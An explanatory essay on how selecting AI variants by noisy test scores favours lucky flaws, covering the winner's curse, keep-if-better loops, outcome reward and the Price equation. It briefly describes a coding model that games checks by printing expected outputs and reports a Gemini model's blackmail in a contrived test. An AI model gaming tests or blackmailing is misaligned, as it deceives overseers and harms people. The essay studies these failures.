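# Why selecting on realized success entrenches lucky mistakes in AI systems

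## What it means to select on realized success

Selecting on realized success means keeping the options that turned out well when someone tried them. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) do this at nearly every stage. They make several versions of a system, test each one, keep the version with the best result and start the next round from there. The method takes little effort, and developers don't have to know why one version beats another. But a test result reflects luck as well as quality, so the best-scoring version may have won partly by luck, and it may carry a flaw that happened to do no harm during the test.

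Suppose, for example, that someone asks a language model to simplify the fraction 16/64, and it strikes out both 6s and answers 1/4. The answer is correct, but the method is nonsense. It turns 13/39 into 1/9, when the right answer is 1/3. There are 360 fractions smaller than one with a two-digit numerator and denominator, no zeros, and a numerator whose last digit matches the denominator's first. Striking out the matching digits gives the right value for exactly four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98.

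Suppose training rewards the model whenever its final answer is right. On 16/64, striking out the 6s earns the same reward as properly dividing top and bottom by 16, because the grader checks only the answer. The digit-striking is then a lucky mistake, meaning a flawed component that survives because it coincided with a good outcome. It scores 100% on a test consisting of 16/64 alone. A longer test would probably have caught it, since it would most likely score zero on twenty fractions drawn at random from the 360.

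### The common pattern

Selecting on realized success means producing variants, scoring each one on a finite test, then keeping the winner and building on it. Each variant is a candidate, and the version it must beat is the incumbent. A candidate's true quality is how well it would do on average over all the cases that matter. Nobody can run all those cases, so developers work with a measured score, which is true quality plus some error. Four activities in AI development follow this procedure, though they look very different from one another.

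Training a neural network means adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers in many small steps. Along the way, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. In checkpoint selection, they score several checkpoints on the same questions and keep the one with the highest score. Neighboring checkpoints often differ very little, so a few lucky answers can determine which one developers keep.

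A hyperparameter is a setting that developers choose before training starts, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's numbers. A hyperparameter search trains a model with each of many settings and keeps the setting whose model scored best. Every run also has a seed, a number that fixes its random choices, such as the model's starting values or the order of the training examples. A mediocre setting can therefore win because of a lucky seed.

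In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes the behavior behind well-rewarded attempts more likely. The candidates are ways of tackling a problem, and the algorithm repeatedly selects among them without a person looking at each choice. If the reward depends only on the final result, it can strengthen everything the model did to get there, including digit-striking.

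Safety interventions are changes to training or deployment meant to reduce unwanted behavior, such as extra training on refusing dangerous requests or a filter on the model's output. A lab might try several, count the bad responses on a test before and after each, and adopt the one that reduced the count most. When the behavior is rare, there are few bad responses to count, so luck has more influence on which intervention the lab picks. The lab may then tune its later safeguards around that intervention.

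In all four cases, it matters which test items developers use to pick the winner. Those items are the selection set. Developers never use the items in a held-out set to choose, so a candidate cannot have won by being lucky on them. The winner's inflation is its score on the selection set minus its score on the held-out set.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who worry about this pattern often conflate three claims: the winner's score is too high, the winner was the wrong choice, and the wrong choice will persist. Either of the first two can be true while the next is false.

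The best-established consequence of selecting on realized success is that the winner's score tends to be too high. In *The optimizer's curse*, the decision analysts Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because picking the top score favors candidates that happened to be overestimated. It is called the winner's curse, and a fresh measurement of the winner is enough to check for it. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) made that measurement on language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better. The final instruction's score on the selection set exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had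 256.

A winner with an inflated score can still be a good pick. If ten checkpoints are equally good, the top scorer's score is too high, but choosing it does no harm. If one candidate is far better than the rest, it will probably win despite the noise, and its score will again be somewhat inflated. Showing that a choice was wrong requires measuring the losers too, or at least the incumbent that the winner replaced. Hu and Tang did this in some of their runs, scoring every candidate on 600 held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence starting instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites, depending on the setting, improved on their incumbent. A rule that accepts any rewrite with a higher measured score therefore had many chances to accept a harmful one.

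In their experiments, larger selection sets reduced the inflation. They also brought larger held-out gains on TREC, where the model sorts questions into categories, but not on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Less inflation therefore doesn't always mean that the loops chose better instructions.

How long a bad choice lasts also matters, since one that developers undo a week later does little damage. A bad choice can last through lock-in, where an incumbent's lucky score makes it hard for better candidates to replace it. Suppose the incumbent has a true quality of 70 but scored 78 on the selection set. A candidate with a true quality of 74 is measured accurately, scores 74, and loses. If the developers keep using the same items, and new candidates don't share the incumbent's luck on them, those candidates will have to beat a score 8 points above the incumbent's true quality.

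How often this happens in practice is less clear. Hu and Tang found a pattern in their loops consistent with lock-in, but they did not isolate the mechanism. In the one setting where they drew a new selection set every round, so that the incumbent could not keep a lucky score from an earlier round, the final gain did not rise. That test was exploratory and used three seeds, so it is weak evidence against lock-in. A bar that is too high also keeps out harmful changes, which is useful when most proposals are harmful.

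Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* discusses learners that keep trying whatever looks good and avoid whatever looks bad. They correct their overestimates because they keep collecting evidence about the options they favor, but their underestimates persist because they stop testing the options they avoid. On this account, further tests should expose a lucky incumbent fairly soon, and the more lasting error is dropping a good candidate after one unlucky score. A lucky incumbent stays locked in only under some further condition, such as a stored score that nobody measures again or a selection set that never changes.

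### Lucky mistakes and exploits

Some flaws score well without luck. Suppose a coding model earns reward when its program passes a set of automatic checks, and the model writes a program that recognizes the checks' inputs and prints the expected outputs. The program doesn't solve the task, but it passes every time, with any seed. This is an exploit, a flaw that reliably earns a high score on the test used. A model may first find an exploit by chance, but after that the exploit scores well without further luck.

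A lucky mistake tends to lose its advantage when developers repeat the test with new questions of the same kind and the same grader. Digit-striking, for example, fails on 13/39. An exploit of the grader does just as well the second time, so repeating the test a hundred times would only make developers more confident in the result. To catch an exploit, they need to use a different sort of test or examine how the model got its answer.

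"Repeating the test" here means drawing new questions each time. Rerunning the same questions averages out the randomness in the model's behavior but not the luck of which questions were drawn. Digit-striking, for example, gives the right answer for 16/64 every time. Whether a shortcut counts as an exploit also depends on the test. On an exam made up entirely of the four fractions for which digit-striking works, it would be an exploit, even though it would be useless everywhere else.

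### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists studied accidental reward long before it affected the training of language models. B. F. Skinner's 1948 paper *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* described an experiment in which a clock swung a food hopper into each hungry pigeon's cage at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed habits clear enough for two observers to agree on how to count them. One turned counterclockwise around the cage, another thrust its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads from side to side.

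Skinner reasoned that each bird happened to be doing something when the food arrived, and so tended to do it again. The next delivery was then more likely to come while the bird was doing the same thing, which strengthened the habit further. After Skinner switched off the clock, one bird made more than 10,000 of its side-to-side hops before it more or less stopped. He compared the birds' habits to the rituals of card players who want to change their luck.

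This is still an excellent account of how reward can be credited to the wrong cause, but it has held up poorly as an explanation of what pigeons do. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the procedure in *The "Superstition" Experiment* and recorded the birds' behavior second by second. Nearly all of the birds came to peck shortly before food was due. The more varied activities, such as circling and wing-flapping, came earlier in the interval and rarely coincided with food, so accidental reward could hardly have reinforced them.

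Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, did not see that pecking in their first experiment, but they did see four birds behave almost identically. After a feeding, the birds circled away and then bobbed, stepped and bumped along the wall that held the hopper. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that the birds were showing fragments of their species' ordinary food-seeking behavior. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) review the later literature in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*. They also argue against accidental reward as the main cause, and note that Skinner's paper rested almost entirely on anecdotal observation. The evidence from people is thin as well. In one experiment they describe, only three of 20 students developed consistent superstitious habits.

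The reasoning that undermined Skinner's account also applies to AI. If chance rewards shape a habit, separate learners should end up with different habits. If they all end up with the same one, something in the learners or their surroundings is probably producing it. So when training runs with different seeds all arrive at the same flaw, an exploit or a bias built into the model is a better guess than luck.

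A second line of work came from the study of organizations. In 1984 J. Richard Harrison and James March wrote about postdecision surprise, the letdown after an organization adopts the alternative with the best forecast. Smith and Winkler later named this effect the optimizer's curse, and Hu and Tang cite both papers as sources for their own model. Organization theorists also borrowed the word "superstitious" from the pigeon research. By 1988 they were writing of "superstitious learning" in firms, where people feel they are learning from experience but have misread which actions produced which results.

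People also misjudge decisions even when they know the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, including the probabilities known to the decision maker. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that relieves pain and adds five years of life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the same decision 0.85 on average if the patient lived and −0.05 if the patient died.

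The original study had only twenty students, but its result has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, reran the heart-surgery case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The gap was larger than in the original, perhaps because nobody could remember and repeat an earlier rating. It appeared even among participants who said outcomes should not count.

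Knowing that the evidence is selective may not help much either. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed people five successful companies and named either founders who had dropped out of college or ones who had graduated. Participants had to acknowledge that the examples were one-sided, yet those who saw dropouts were still 55 percentage points more likely than those who saw graduates to bet on a company with a dropout founder. The participants weren't choosing safety interventions at an AI lab, and professionals with data may do better, but a lab's staff do see outcomes before they judge the decisions behind them.

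Baron and Hershey acknowledged that outcomes can be useful evidence. If an observer does not know what the decision maker knew, a bad result is a reasonable, if fallible, sign of a bad decision, and an observer can learn the odds from the results of many similar decisions. The students they tested made an error because they already knew the odds and still let the result sway them. AI developers seldom know the odds beforehand. They usually cannot work out from first principles which checkpoint or setting is better, so they have to rely on results, and it is hard to decide how much a particular result should count.

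## Why the best of many noisy scores is often not the best candidate

How much a result should count depends on how much the candidates differ in quality and how noisy the test is. The top score mostly reflects quality when the candidates differ a lot and the test is long, but mostly luck when they are nearly alike and the test is short. A small mathematical model quantifies the share of each.

### Splitting the winner's lead into quality and luck

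Suppose a developer has K candidates whose true qualities follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation s, which is roughly how far a typical candidate lies from the average. The errors in their measured scores also follow a normal distribution, with mean zero and standard deviation e, and are independent of the true qualities and of one another.

Take s = 1 percentage point and e = 2 points, and consider a candidate that scored 4 points above the average. Perhaps it really is 4 points better and had no luck at all, but candidates four standard deviations above their peers are extraordinarily rare. Perhaps it is an average candidate with 4 points of luck, which is only two standard deviations of error and happens now and then. The likeliest split lies in between. For bell curves it is the one that makes (quality/s)² + (luck/e)² as small as possible, and here that means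 0.8 points of quality and 3.2 points of luck. In general, the expected true lead is the measured lead multiplied by

h² = s² / (s² + e²),

which comes to one fifth in this case. As Hu and Tang point out, this is the breeder's equation from genetics. Animal breeders use it to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will show up in the offspring.

The same fraction applies to the winner. The candidates are independent, so the others' lower scores add no information about the winner's quality beyond its own score. But the winner's score is always extreme, so there is a lot of luck to subtract from it.

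The top scorer's expected lead over the average grows with the number of candidates, K. It equals the standard deviation of the measured scores, √(s² + e²), times the expected maximum of K draws from a bell curve with average zero and standard deviation one. That maximum is 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen.

Suppose a developer saves 16 checkpoints from a training run and gives each the same test of 525 questions. Each checkpoint gets about 70% right, so the standard error of one score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 525), or 2 points. If the checkpoints' true qualities have a standard deviation of 1 point, their measured scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24 points. The highest of 16 normally distributed scores is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner should lead the average by about 2.24 × 1.77 ≈ 4.0 points on the test. Its true lead should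 be about 0.8 points, a fifth of that, because differences in true quality account for only a fifth of the variance in scores.

The truly best of the sixteen checkpoints leads the average by 1.77 points, so the developer misses out on about a point of quality. The top scorer is the truly best checkpoint only about one time in five, compared with one time in sixteen for a random pick.

### More candidates, or more questions

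The developer could try to do better by testing more checkpoints or by writing a longer test. These have quite different effects on the winner's expected lead over the average, shown here in percentage points:

| Checkpoints | Questions | Measured lead | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 525 | 2.30 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 525 | 3.95 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 525 | 5.61 | 1.12 |
| 16 | 2,100 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 8,400 | 1.97 | 1.58 |

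Testing more checkpoints raises both the winner's measured lead and its true lead. The true lead stays at a fifth of the measured one, so the gap between them widens from 1.8 points with four checkpoints to 4.5 points with a hundred. Adding questions to the test shrinks the measured lead but increases the true lead. The search therefore finds a better checkpoint when the test is longer, though a developer who sees the winner's margin shrink might think the search has gone badly.

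Asking more questions often helps more than testing more checkpoints. Testing 100 checkpoints on 525 questions takes 52,500 graded answers, while testing 16 on 2,100 takes 33,600 and finds a slightly better winner. With only 8,400 answers, it makes little difference whether the developer tests 8 checkpoints on 1,050 questions each, which would give the winner a true lead of 0.82 points, or 16 on 525, which would give 0.79. Testing 64 on 131 questions each would reduce the lead to 0.57.

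### A proof that needs no bell curves

The sizes of these effects depend on the bell curves, but their direction doesn't. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that requires only unbiased scores, meaning that each candidate's errors average out to zero. Call the top scorer W and the truly best candidate B. W scored at least as high as B, and W's true quality is no higher than B's, so score minus true quality is at least as large for W as for B. This difference averages zero for B because B's score is unbiased, so on average W's score equals or exceeds W's true quality.

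Smith and Winkler measured this disappointment in units of the error's standard deviation, in examples that Ben-Haim's notes reproduce. With equally good options, it is 0.85 for three options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. When the options truly differ, the best one wins more often and the disappointment shrinks, though more slowly than their original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the paper after tracing a wrong number to an error in their simulation. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation of error apart, the best option wins 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported. At two standard deviations apart, the best option wins 92% of the time and the average disappointment is still 0.21.

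### Loops that get worse while their scores rise

In a checkpoint search, the developer must choose one of the sixteen checkpoints. A keep-if-better loop like Hu and Tang's can also keep the incumbent, which may be better than adopting any of the proposals. The measured gain is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's, and e is the standard deviation of the error in that gain.

Suppose a proposed change would make the system worse by e, where e is one standard deviation of the measurement noise. It will look like an improvement only if noise raises its score by more than e, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases the noise averages 1.53e, so the accepted change shows an average gain of 0.53e even though it makes the system worse by e. This happens even when there is only one proposal. Hu and Tang note that the measured gain is unbiased before the decision. The acceptance rule creates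 the bias by discarding every case in which noise lowered the score or raised it by less than e.

If e is 2 points, the loop would accept about sixteen of a hundred such proposals. Together these would lower true performance by about 32 points, but the loop would log them as improvements totaling about 17 points.

The problem gets worse if the loop tries several harmful candidates per round and keeps the best scorer. With four candidates whose errors are independent, the loop adopts a harmful change in half of all rounds, and with sixteen, it does so in 94%. Extra candidates improved the winner in the checkpoint search, but here every candidate is worse than the incumbent, so extra candidates only make it more likely that one is accepted by luck. Using more questions does help. With four times as many, the same harmful change passes 2.3% of the time instead of 16%.

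Hu and Tang prove a general version of this for loops in which every proposal does the same amount of harm and each round uses fresh questions. Performance drifts downward at a steady average rate, even though every accepted change shows a gain. They identify the drift as regressional Goodhart, a term from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of the ways a measure stops being useful once people select on it. In the regressional variety, the measure consists of the goal plus some noise, so selecting for high values selects for both, without anyone gaming the measure. Hu and Tang also compare the drift to the chance spread of slightly harmful mutations through a population.

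Their premise is plausible, since most of the later rewrites in their own loops were harmful. But the result is local. Real proposals differ from one another, and a worse incumbent is easier to improve, so performance would not fall forever. Most loops also reuse the same questions, which makes lock-in possible and means the proof does not cover them.

### How large a gain should be before accepting it

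If most proposals are harmful, a small measured gain is probably luck, and the loop should demand more. The model gives the exact amount. Let μ be the average true effect of a proposal, which is negative when most do harm, and s the standard deviation of those effects. After seeing a measured gain x, the best estimate of the true gain is μ + h²(x − μ). That estimate is above zero only when

x > −μe²/s².

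Suppose proposals lose 1 point on average, with s = 1 and e = 2. The threshold is 4 points, so a change that appears to gain 3 should be rejected. With four times as many questions, the threshold falls to 1 point. If proposals neither help nor hurt on average, the threshold is zero, and "keep whatever scores better" is the right rule.

The threshold can be negative. In pilot runs that Hu and Tang used to estimate these quantities, first rewrites of a bare one-line instruction for sorting questions gained 5.6 points on average, and later rewrites lost 9.4. With 16 test questions and an error of about 8 points, a first rewrite would pass under the formula even if it only tied with the original. A later rewrite would need a measured gain of nearly 12 points, which means two more correct answers.

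The usual alternative is a significance test, which accepts a change if a change with no effect would be unlikely to show such a large gain. At the common 5% level, the gain must exceed 1.64 standard errors, whatever the proposals are like. This is too lenient in the example with the 4-point threshold, since it would accept gains of 3.3 points. It can also be too strict. In *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020) consider a firm whose ideas lose 5% of revenue on average, with a standard deviation of 5%. If the firm tries an idea in 110 of its branches, it should adopt the idea when revenue there rises by more than about 1.6%. The 5% significance test would require a rise of 4.7% and so reject many profitable ideas.

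Firms that already run significance tests could keep their software and change only the cutoff. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any distribution of true effects, some cutoff reproduces the best decision. Assuming that running tests and adopting changes cost nothing, the paper finds that the best cutoff for experiments at Netflix, where three of its four authors worked, was much looser than 5%.

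The simple formula assumes that the developer knows μ, s and e, that the effects and errors follow bell curves, that the errors are independent, and that each decision uses fresh questions. It also maximizes the expected gain from one decision and ignores how that decision affects later rounds. These limitations matter in practice, because calibrated thresholds did not improve complete runs in Hu and Tang's experiments.

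### Errors that all candidates share

The 16-checkpoint example assumed that the checkpoints' errors were independent, which is too pessimistic because all sixteen answered the same questions. If the test had many hard questions, every score dropped together and the ranking stayed the same. Only the part of the error that differs between candidates can make a worse candidate score highest.

Smith and Winkler illustrated this with two equally good options whose scores are each equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, so the winner's score is inflated on average. If the errors always match, the winner's score is too high half the time and too low the other half, so it is not inflated on average.

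How much this matters for the checkpoints depends on how often two of them disagree, with one right and the other wrong on the same question. If their errors were independent, two checkpoints with 70% accuracy would disagree on 42% of questions. Checkpoints from one training run usually disagree far less often. If they disagreed on only 10%, the error specific to each would be about 1 point instead of 2. The winner would then lead by 2.5 points on the test and 1.25 points in true accuracy, the same as with independent errors and four times as many questions.

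Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, found a gap of this kind in their own automated search software for machine-learning models, which had been scoring every model it tried on the test data and reporting the best score. Given the size of the test sets and the number of models tried, they calculated that this could inflate accuracy by up to 1.30 points. They measured the inflation by comparing the best test score with the test score of the model they would have chosen on separate data. The difference was 0.11 points with two models and 0.27 with eighty.

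Shared errors probably explain much of the fivefold gap, though not all of it. The upper bound used √(2 ln K) for the expected maximum of K draws, which is about a quarter too high for the assumed 40 models. The measured difference is also smaller because it compares the top score with that of an already well-chosen model instead of an average one. That difference is an average, and it varied widely across datasets. It was exactly zero on two thirds of them and 3.25 points on one.

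### Errors that fresh data do not remove

The usual cure for the winner's curse is sample splitting, which means choosing the winner on one half of the data and scoring it on the other. This works when the score is a plain average of observed results, but it can fail when the score comes from a model that predicts unobserved results.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) give an example in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. Suppose the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose, reaches 100 at 99% of the maximum dose, and then drops to zero at the maximum. An analyst with unlimited data fits a straight line through the origin. The line fits very well, with a typical error of under 6 points across all doses. But it keeps rising to the end, so the analyst picks the maximum dose and expects a benefit of 99.5, when the true benefit is zero. Splitting the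 data does not correct the error, because both halves produce the same line.

Bastani and colleagues found the same problem in a realistic simulation of assigning refugees to 43 U.S. locations. In the simulation, no assignment could raise the expected employment rate above that of a random one. The standard method trains a model to predict each person's chance of finding work in each place, then uses such predictions to judge the new assignment. It still estimated gains of around 60%, within the range of 22 to 75% reported in published studies. The methods in those studies may still have produced real gains. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, one of the original teams produced new estimates from actual outcomes to establish that its method helped.

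The cause here is bias rather than luck. Choosing the option with the best prediction favors options the model overestimates, and a second model of the same type tends to overestimate the same ones. Because these errors recur on every repetition, they are more like exploits than lucky mistakes. Bastani and colleagues' argument applies when developers score candidates with a learned model of quality instead of actual results. It does not undermine sample splitting for a fixed list of checkpoints graded on real questions.

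### Why the top scorer is usually still the one to pick

If only the scores distinguish the candidates, and the test measured all of them equally well, a developer should still pick the checkpoint with the highest score but discount the size of its lead. The same h² applies to every candidate, so multiplying each lead by one fifth shrinks the leads without changing their order. The winning checkpoint has only about a one in five chance of being the best, but no other checkpoint has a better chance, and choosing it gains 0.8 points over choosing at random.

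Adjusting for noise can change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one checkpoint leads by 4 points on the 525-question test and another leads by 2 points on a test with four times as many questions. The expected true leads are 0.8 points for the first and 1.0 for the second, so the second is the better choice. Prior knowledge can also change the ranking. A high score from a candidate whose group usually does badly should be adjusted downward more than the same score from a candidate whose group has a good record.

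Running many quick, noisy tests can also make sense. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) studies how an internet company should divide a limited number of users among A/B tests, which show some users a new version of a product and others the old one. The quality of ideas may have fat tails, meaning that a few ideas are far better or worse than a bell curve would make plausible. If the tails are fat enough, the company does best by testing many ideas on small groups. Otherwise, a few large tests are better.

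A preliminary version of the paper, *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), explains when small tests are worth running. If the company adopts only ideas that score several standard errors above the average, a small test will miss modest improvements but detect very large ones. Quadrupling the number of users halves the standard error, so the company can detect successes half as large. Whether that is worth the extra users depends on how common those smaller successes are. If doubling the size of a success makes it less than eight times rarer, most of the value lies in the very large successes, and the first few users assigned to each idea are the most valuable. If doubling the size makes successes more than eight times rarer, a tiny test is nearly worthless because its result is too weak to change anyone's mind.

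Results from about 1,505 experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing fell well on the fat-tailed side. Successes twice as large were only two to four times rarer. Azevedo and colleagues warn against extending the finding to smaller or newer products. They also note that faulty experiments can produce a few huge false results, which make the tails look fatter than they are. Running many small tests can make sense even without fat tails. Sudijono and colleagues found that Netflix should run many more tests than it did even if true effects follow a bell curve, again assuming that testing costs nothing.

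This supports running quick tests, but not accepting every positive result. When ideas lose value on average, a smaller test needs a result more standard errors above zero before the company should adopt the idea. It's also unclear how many choices in AI development have tails that reward this approach. A checkpoint is unlikely to be vastly better than those saved a few steps before or after it. Rewritten instructions vary more, but in Hu and Tang's loops the extreme cases were mostly disasters.

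## How a flawed part survives inside a successful whole

The calculations so far gave each candidate a single overall quality, but real candidates have parts. A checkpoint has many habits, and its answer to a hard question may take hundreds of steps, but developers usually give the checkpoint one score and the answer one reward. A bad habit or step can therefore survive if the rest of the candidate does well enough.

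Credit assignment means deciding which of a system's many steps deserve credit for the result. In reinforcement learning, developers can reward the quality of the steps (process reward) or only the final result (outcome reward). Outcome reward takes much less work, since the grader only has to compare the final answer with the right one. But it gives the training algorithm only one number for the whole attempt, and the simplest algorithms apply that number equally to every step.

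### One reward for every step

Language models usually learn from rewards through a policy gradient. The model attempts the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average. In its simplest form, the update is

Δθ = η Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄) Σₜ ∇log π(aᵢₜ).

Here θ stands for the model's internal numbers and η for the learning rate. Rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, R̄ is the average reward, and π(aᵢₜ) is the probability the model gave to the step it took at point t of that attempt. ∇log π(aᵢₜ) is the change to the internal numbers that would make that step more likely. The credit, Rᵢ − R̄, doesn't depend on t, so every step in an attempt gets the same credit, including any blunders.

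*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) derives how one such update changes the probability of a single token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. To a first approximation, the change equals the learning rate times the credit times a quantity that is never negative. So the token becomes more likely if the attempt beat the average and less likely if it fell short, whether or not the token affected the result.

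Suppose a model attempts to simplify 16/64 eight times. In four attempts it strikes out the 6s and gets 1/4. In the other four it divides top and bottom by 16, but makes an arithmetic mistake in two of those attempts and gets a wrong answer. Six of the eight answers are right, so the average reward is 0.75. Subtracting that average from each reward gives a credit of +0.25 for a right answer and −0.75 for a wrong one. The four digit-striking attempts receive 4 × 0.25 = +1, and the four dividing attempts receive 2 × 0.25 − 2 × 0.75 = −1. The update therefore makes the nonsensical method more likely and the sound one less likely.

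A question like 13/39 has the opposite effect. If the model again uses each method four times and makes mistakes in half of its divisions, only two of the eight answers are right, and the average reward is 0.25.

| Question | Method | Right answers | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/64 | Striking digits | 4 of 4 | +1 |
| 16/64 | Dividing | 2 of 4 | −1 |
| 13/39 | Striking digits | 0 of 4 | −1 |
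| 13/39 | Dividing | 2 of 4 | +1 |

With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the credits cancel. If only one question in ten is like 13/39, digit-striking earns a total credit of +8 over ten batches. In general, digit-striking becomes more common when the share of questions on which it works exceeds the accuracy of the proper method. That share is only about 1% across the 360 fractions, so training on all of them would almost certainly remove the habit. It survives only if the questions are very unrepresentative or the model is very bad at division. As the model gets better at division, the share of questions on which digit-striking works must rise for the habit to keep growing.

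However, a model doesn't have to use one method for everything. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can lead a model to use different strategies for different problems, drawing on strategies that appeared in its earlier training data. A model might therefore learn to strike digits on 16/64 and divide on 13/39. Adding questions like 13/39 would then limit the bad habit without removing it, and the habit could return on a new question that looks like 16/64 but where striking digits gives the wrong answer.

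### The Price equation

George Price, who worked on the mathematics of evolution, found a general way to describe how selection changes a population. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) gives his equation in this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[wΔz]/w̄.

The trait is z, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. Fitness, w, is the number of descendants an individual leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness. The first term, Cov(w, z), measures selection. It is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more descendants. The second term, E[wΔz], measures transmission. It averages Δz, the difference between a descendant's trait and its ancestor's, giving more weight to ancestors with more descendants.

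The equation almost exactly describes a simple training method in which a developer keeps only the attempts with right answers and trains the model to imitate them. In the batch of eight attempts at 16/64, let z be 1 for an attempt that strikes digits and 0 for one that divides, and let w be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Four of the eight attempts strike digits, and all four are among the six with right answers, so the share that strikes digits should rise from 50% to 67%.

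The selection term gives the same result. Half of all attempts both strike digits and succeed, so the covariance between striking digits and success is 0.5 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.125. Dividing by the average fitness of 0.75 gives 0.167, so the share of attempts that strike digits rises by about 17 percentage points. If the model copies imperfectly and uses division instead in a tenth of the cases where its examples struck digits, the transmission term is −0.067 and the new share is 60%.

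The covariance of 0.125, multiplied by the eight attempts, equals the total credit of +1 that digit-striking received in the policy-gradient calculation. This match follows from how policy-gradient training works. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analyzes a model that chooses among several patterns of behavior, each with an adjustable weight. Training changes the logarithm of a pattern's weight at a rate equal to the pattern's share times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. That product is the covariance between using the pattern and earning reward.

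Price's equation is bookkeeping, as *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* also points out. It divides a change into selection and transmission but doesn't predict the covariance in the next round, so someone has to measure that covariance or supply a theory of it.

The transmission term matters because developers often train a new model on answers written by an older one, its teacher. Removing the teacher's bad answers is selection, but Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that it often works surprisingly poorly. They traced two odd traits of Google's Gemini, confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test, largely to the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both traits, but dropping the prompts did not. They don't yet know which features of the remaining data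 transmit the traits.

Price's reasoning also shows where outcome reward falls short. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026), a study of cultural evolution, splits the selection term into selection between groups and selection among the individuals within each group. If an attempt is the group and its steps are the individuals, outcome reward gives every step in the attempt the same fitness, so selection within the attempt is zero. A bad step can become less common only if attempts that contain it fail more often than attempts that don't. Process reward adds selection within the attempt, because a grader can mark down the bad step even when the final answer is right.

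### Hitchhiking

The selection term depends on whether a trait occurs together with success, and a trait can do so without causing it. A useless or harmful trait can therefore spread because it occurs together with a useful one, which biologists call hitchhiking.

Suppose a model solves word problems. In half of its attempts it checks its answer by working backward, which raises its accuracy from 50% to 90%. It also has a habit of rounding numbers halfway through, which lowers its accuracy by 10 points whether it checks or not. But the examples it learned from tended to show the two together, so it rounds in 80% of the attempts where it checks and in 20% of the others. A hundred attempts would look like this on average:

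| | Rounds | Does not round |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 40 attempts, 32 right | 10 attempts, 9 right |
| Does not check | 10 attempts, 4 right | 40 attempts, 20 right |

Rounding lowers accuracy in each row, but across the whole table, attempts with rounding are right 72% of the time and attempts without it 58%. If the developer trains the model on the 65 right answers, the share of attempts that use rounding will rise from 50% to 55%.

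The outcome then depends on how long training continues. Suppose the developer repeats the procedure, and each new model reproduces the four combinations in the proportions they had among the right answers. If the developer stops after five iterations, the model's accuracy has risen from 65% to 81%, but its bad habit of rounding has become more frequent and now appears in 65% of its attempts.

But by then almost every attempt includes a check, so rounding gains little more from occurring alongside one. Attempts that check without rounding now become more common because of their 10-point advantage. Rounding falls below its original 50% by the twelfth round and to 28% by the twentieth. This decline is possible only because some attempts checked without rounding from the start. If none had, and the model had never separated the two habits, rounding would have spread to every attempt.

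### Chance associations and stable ones

The association between rounding and success in this example is stable. A developer who collected a million attempts instead of a hundred would still find the 14-point gap. Other associations that come from chance shrink with more attempts.

A habit that has no effect can easily look very helpful or very harmful in a small sample. If a model is right half the time and the habit appears at random in half of its attempts, the difference in success rate between attempts with and without the habit has a standard error of about 35 percentage points over eight attempts, 3.5 over 800, and 0.35 over 80,000. The same noise limits how fast training can detect a small harm. If a flaw lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points, the expected difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 10,000 attempts.

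Large training runs have far more than that. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning run that generated over 100 million attempts in four weeks. If a developer collected all those attempts independently and updated the model once at the end, chance would hardly matter. Real training updates the model after each batch, and the updated model produces the next batch. An early chance result can therefore change which evidence the algorithm collects later.

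### How early luck can become permanent

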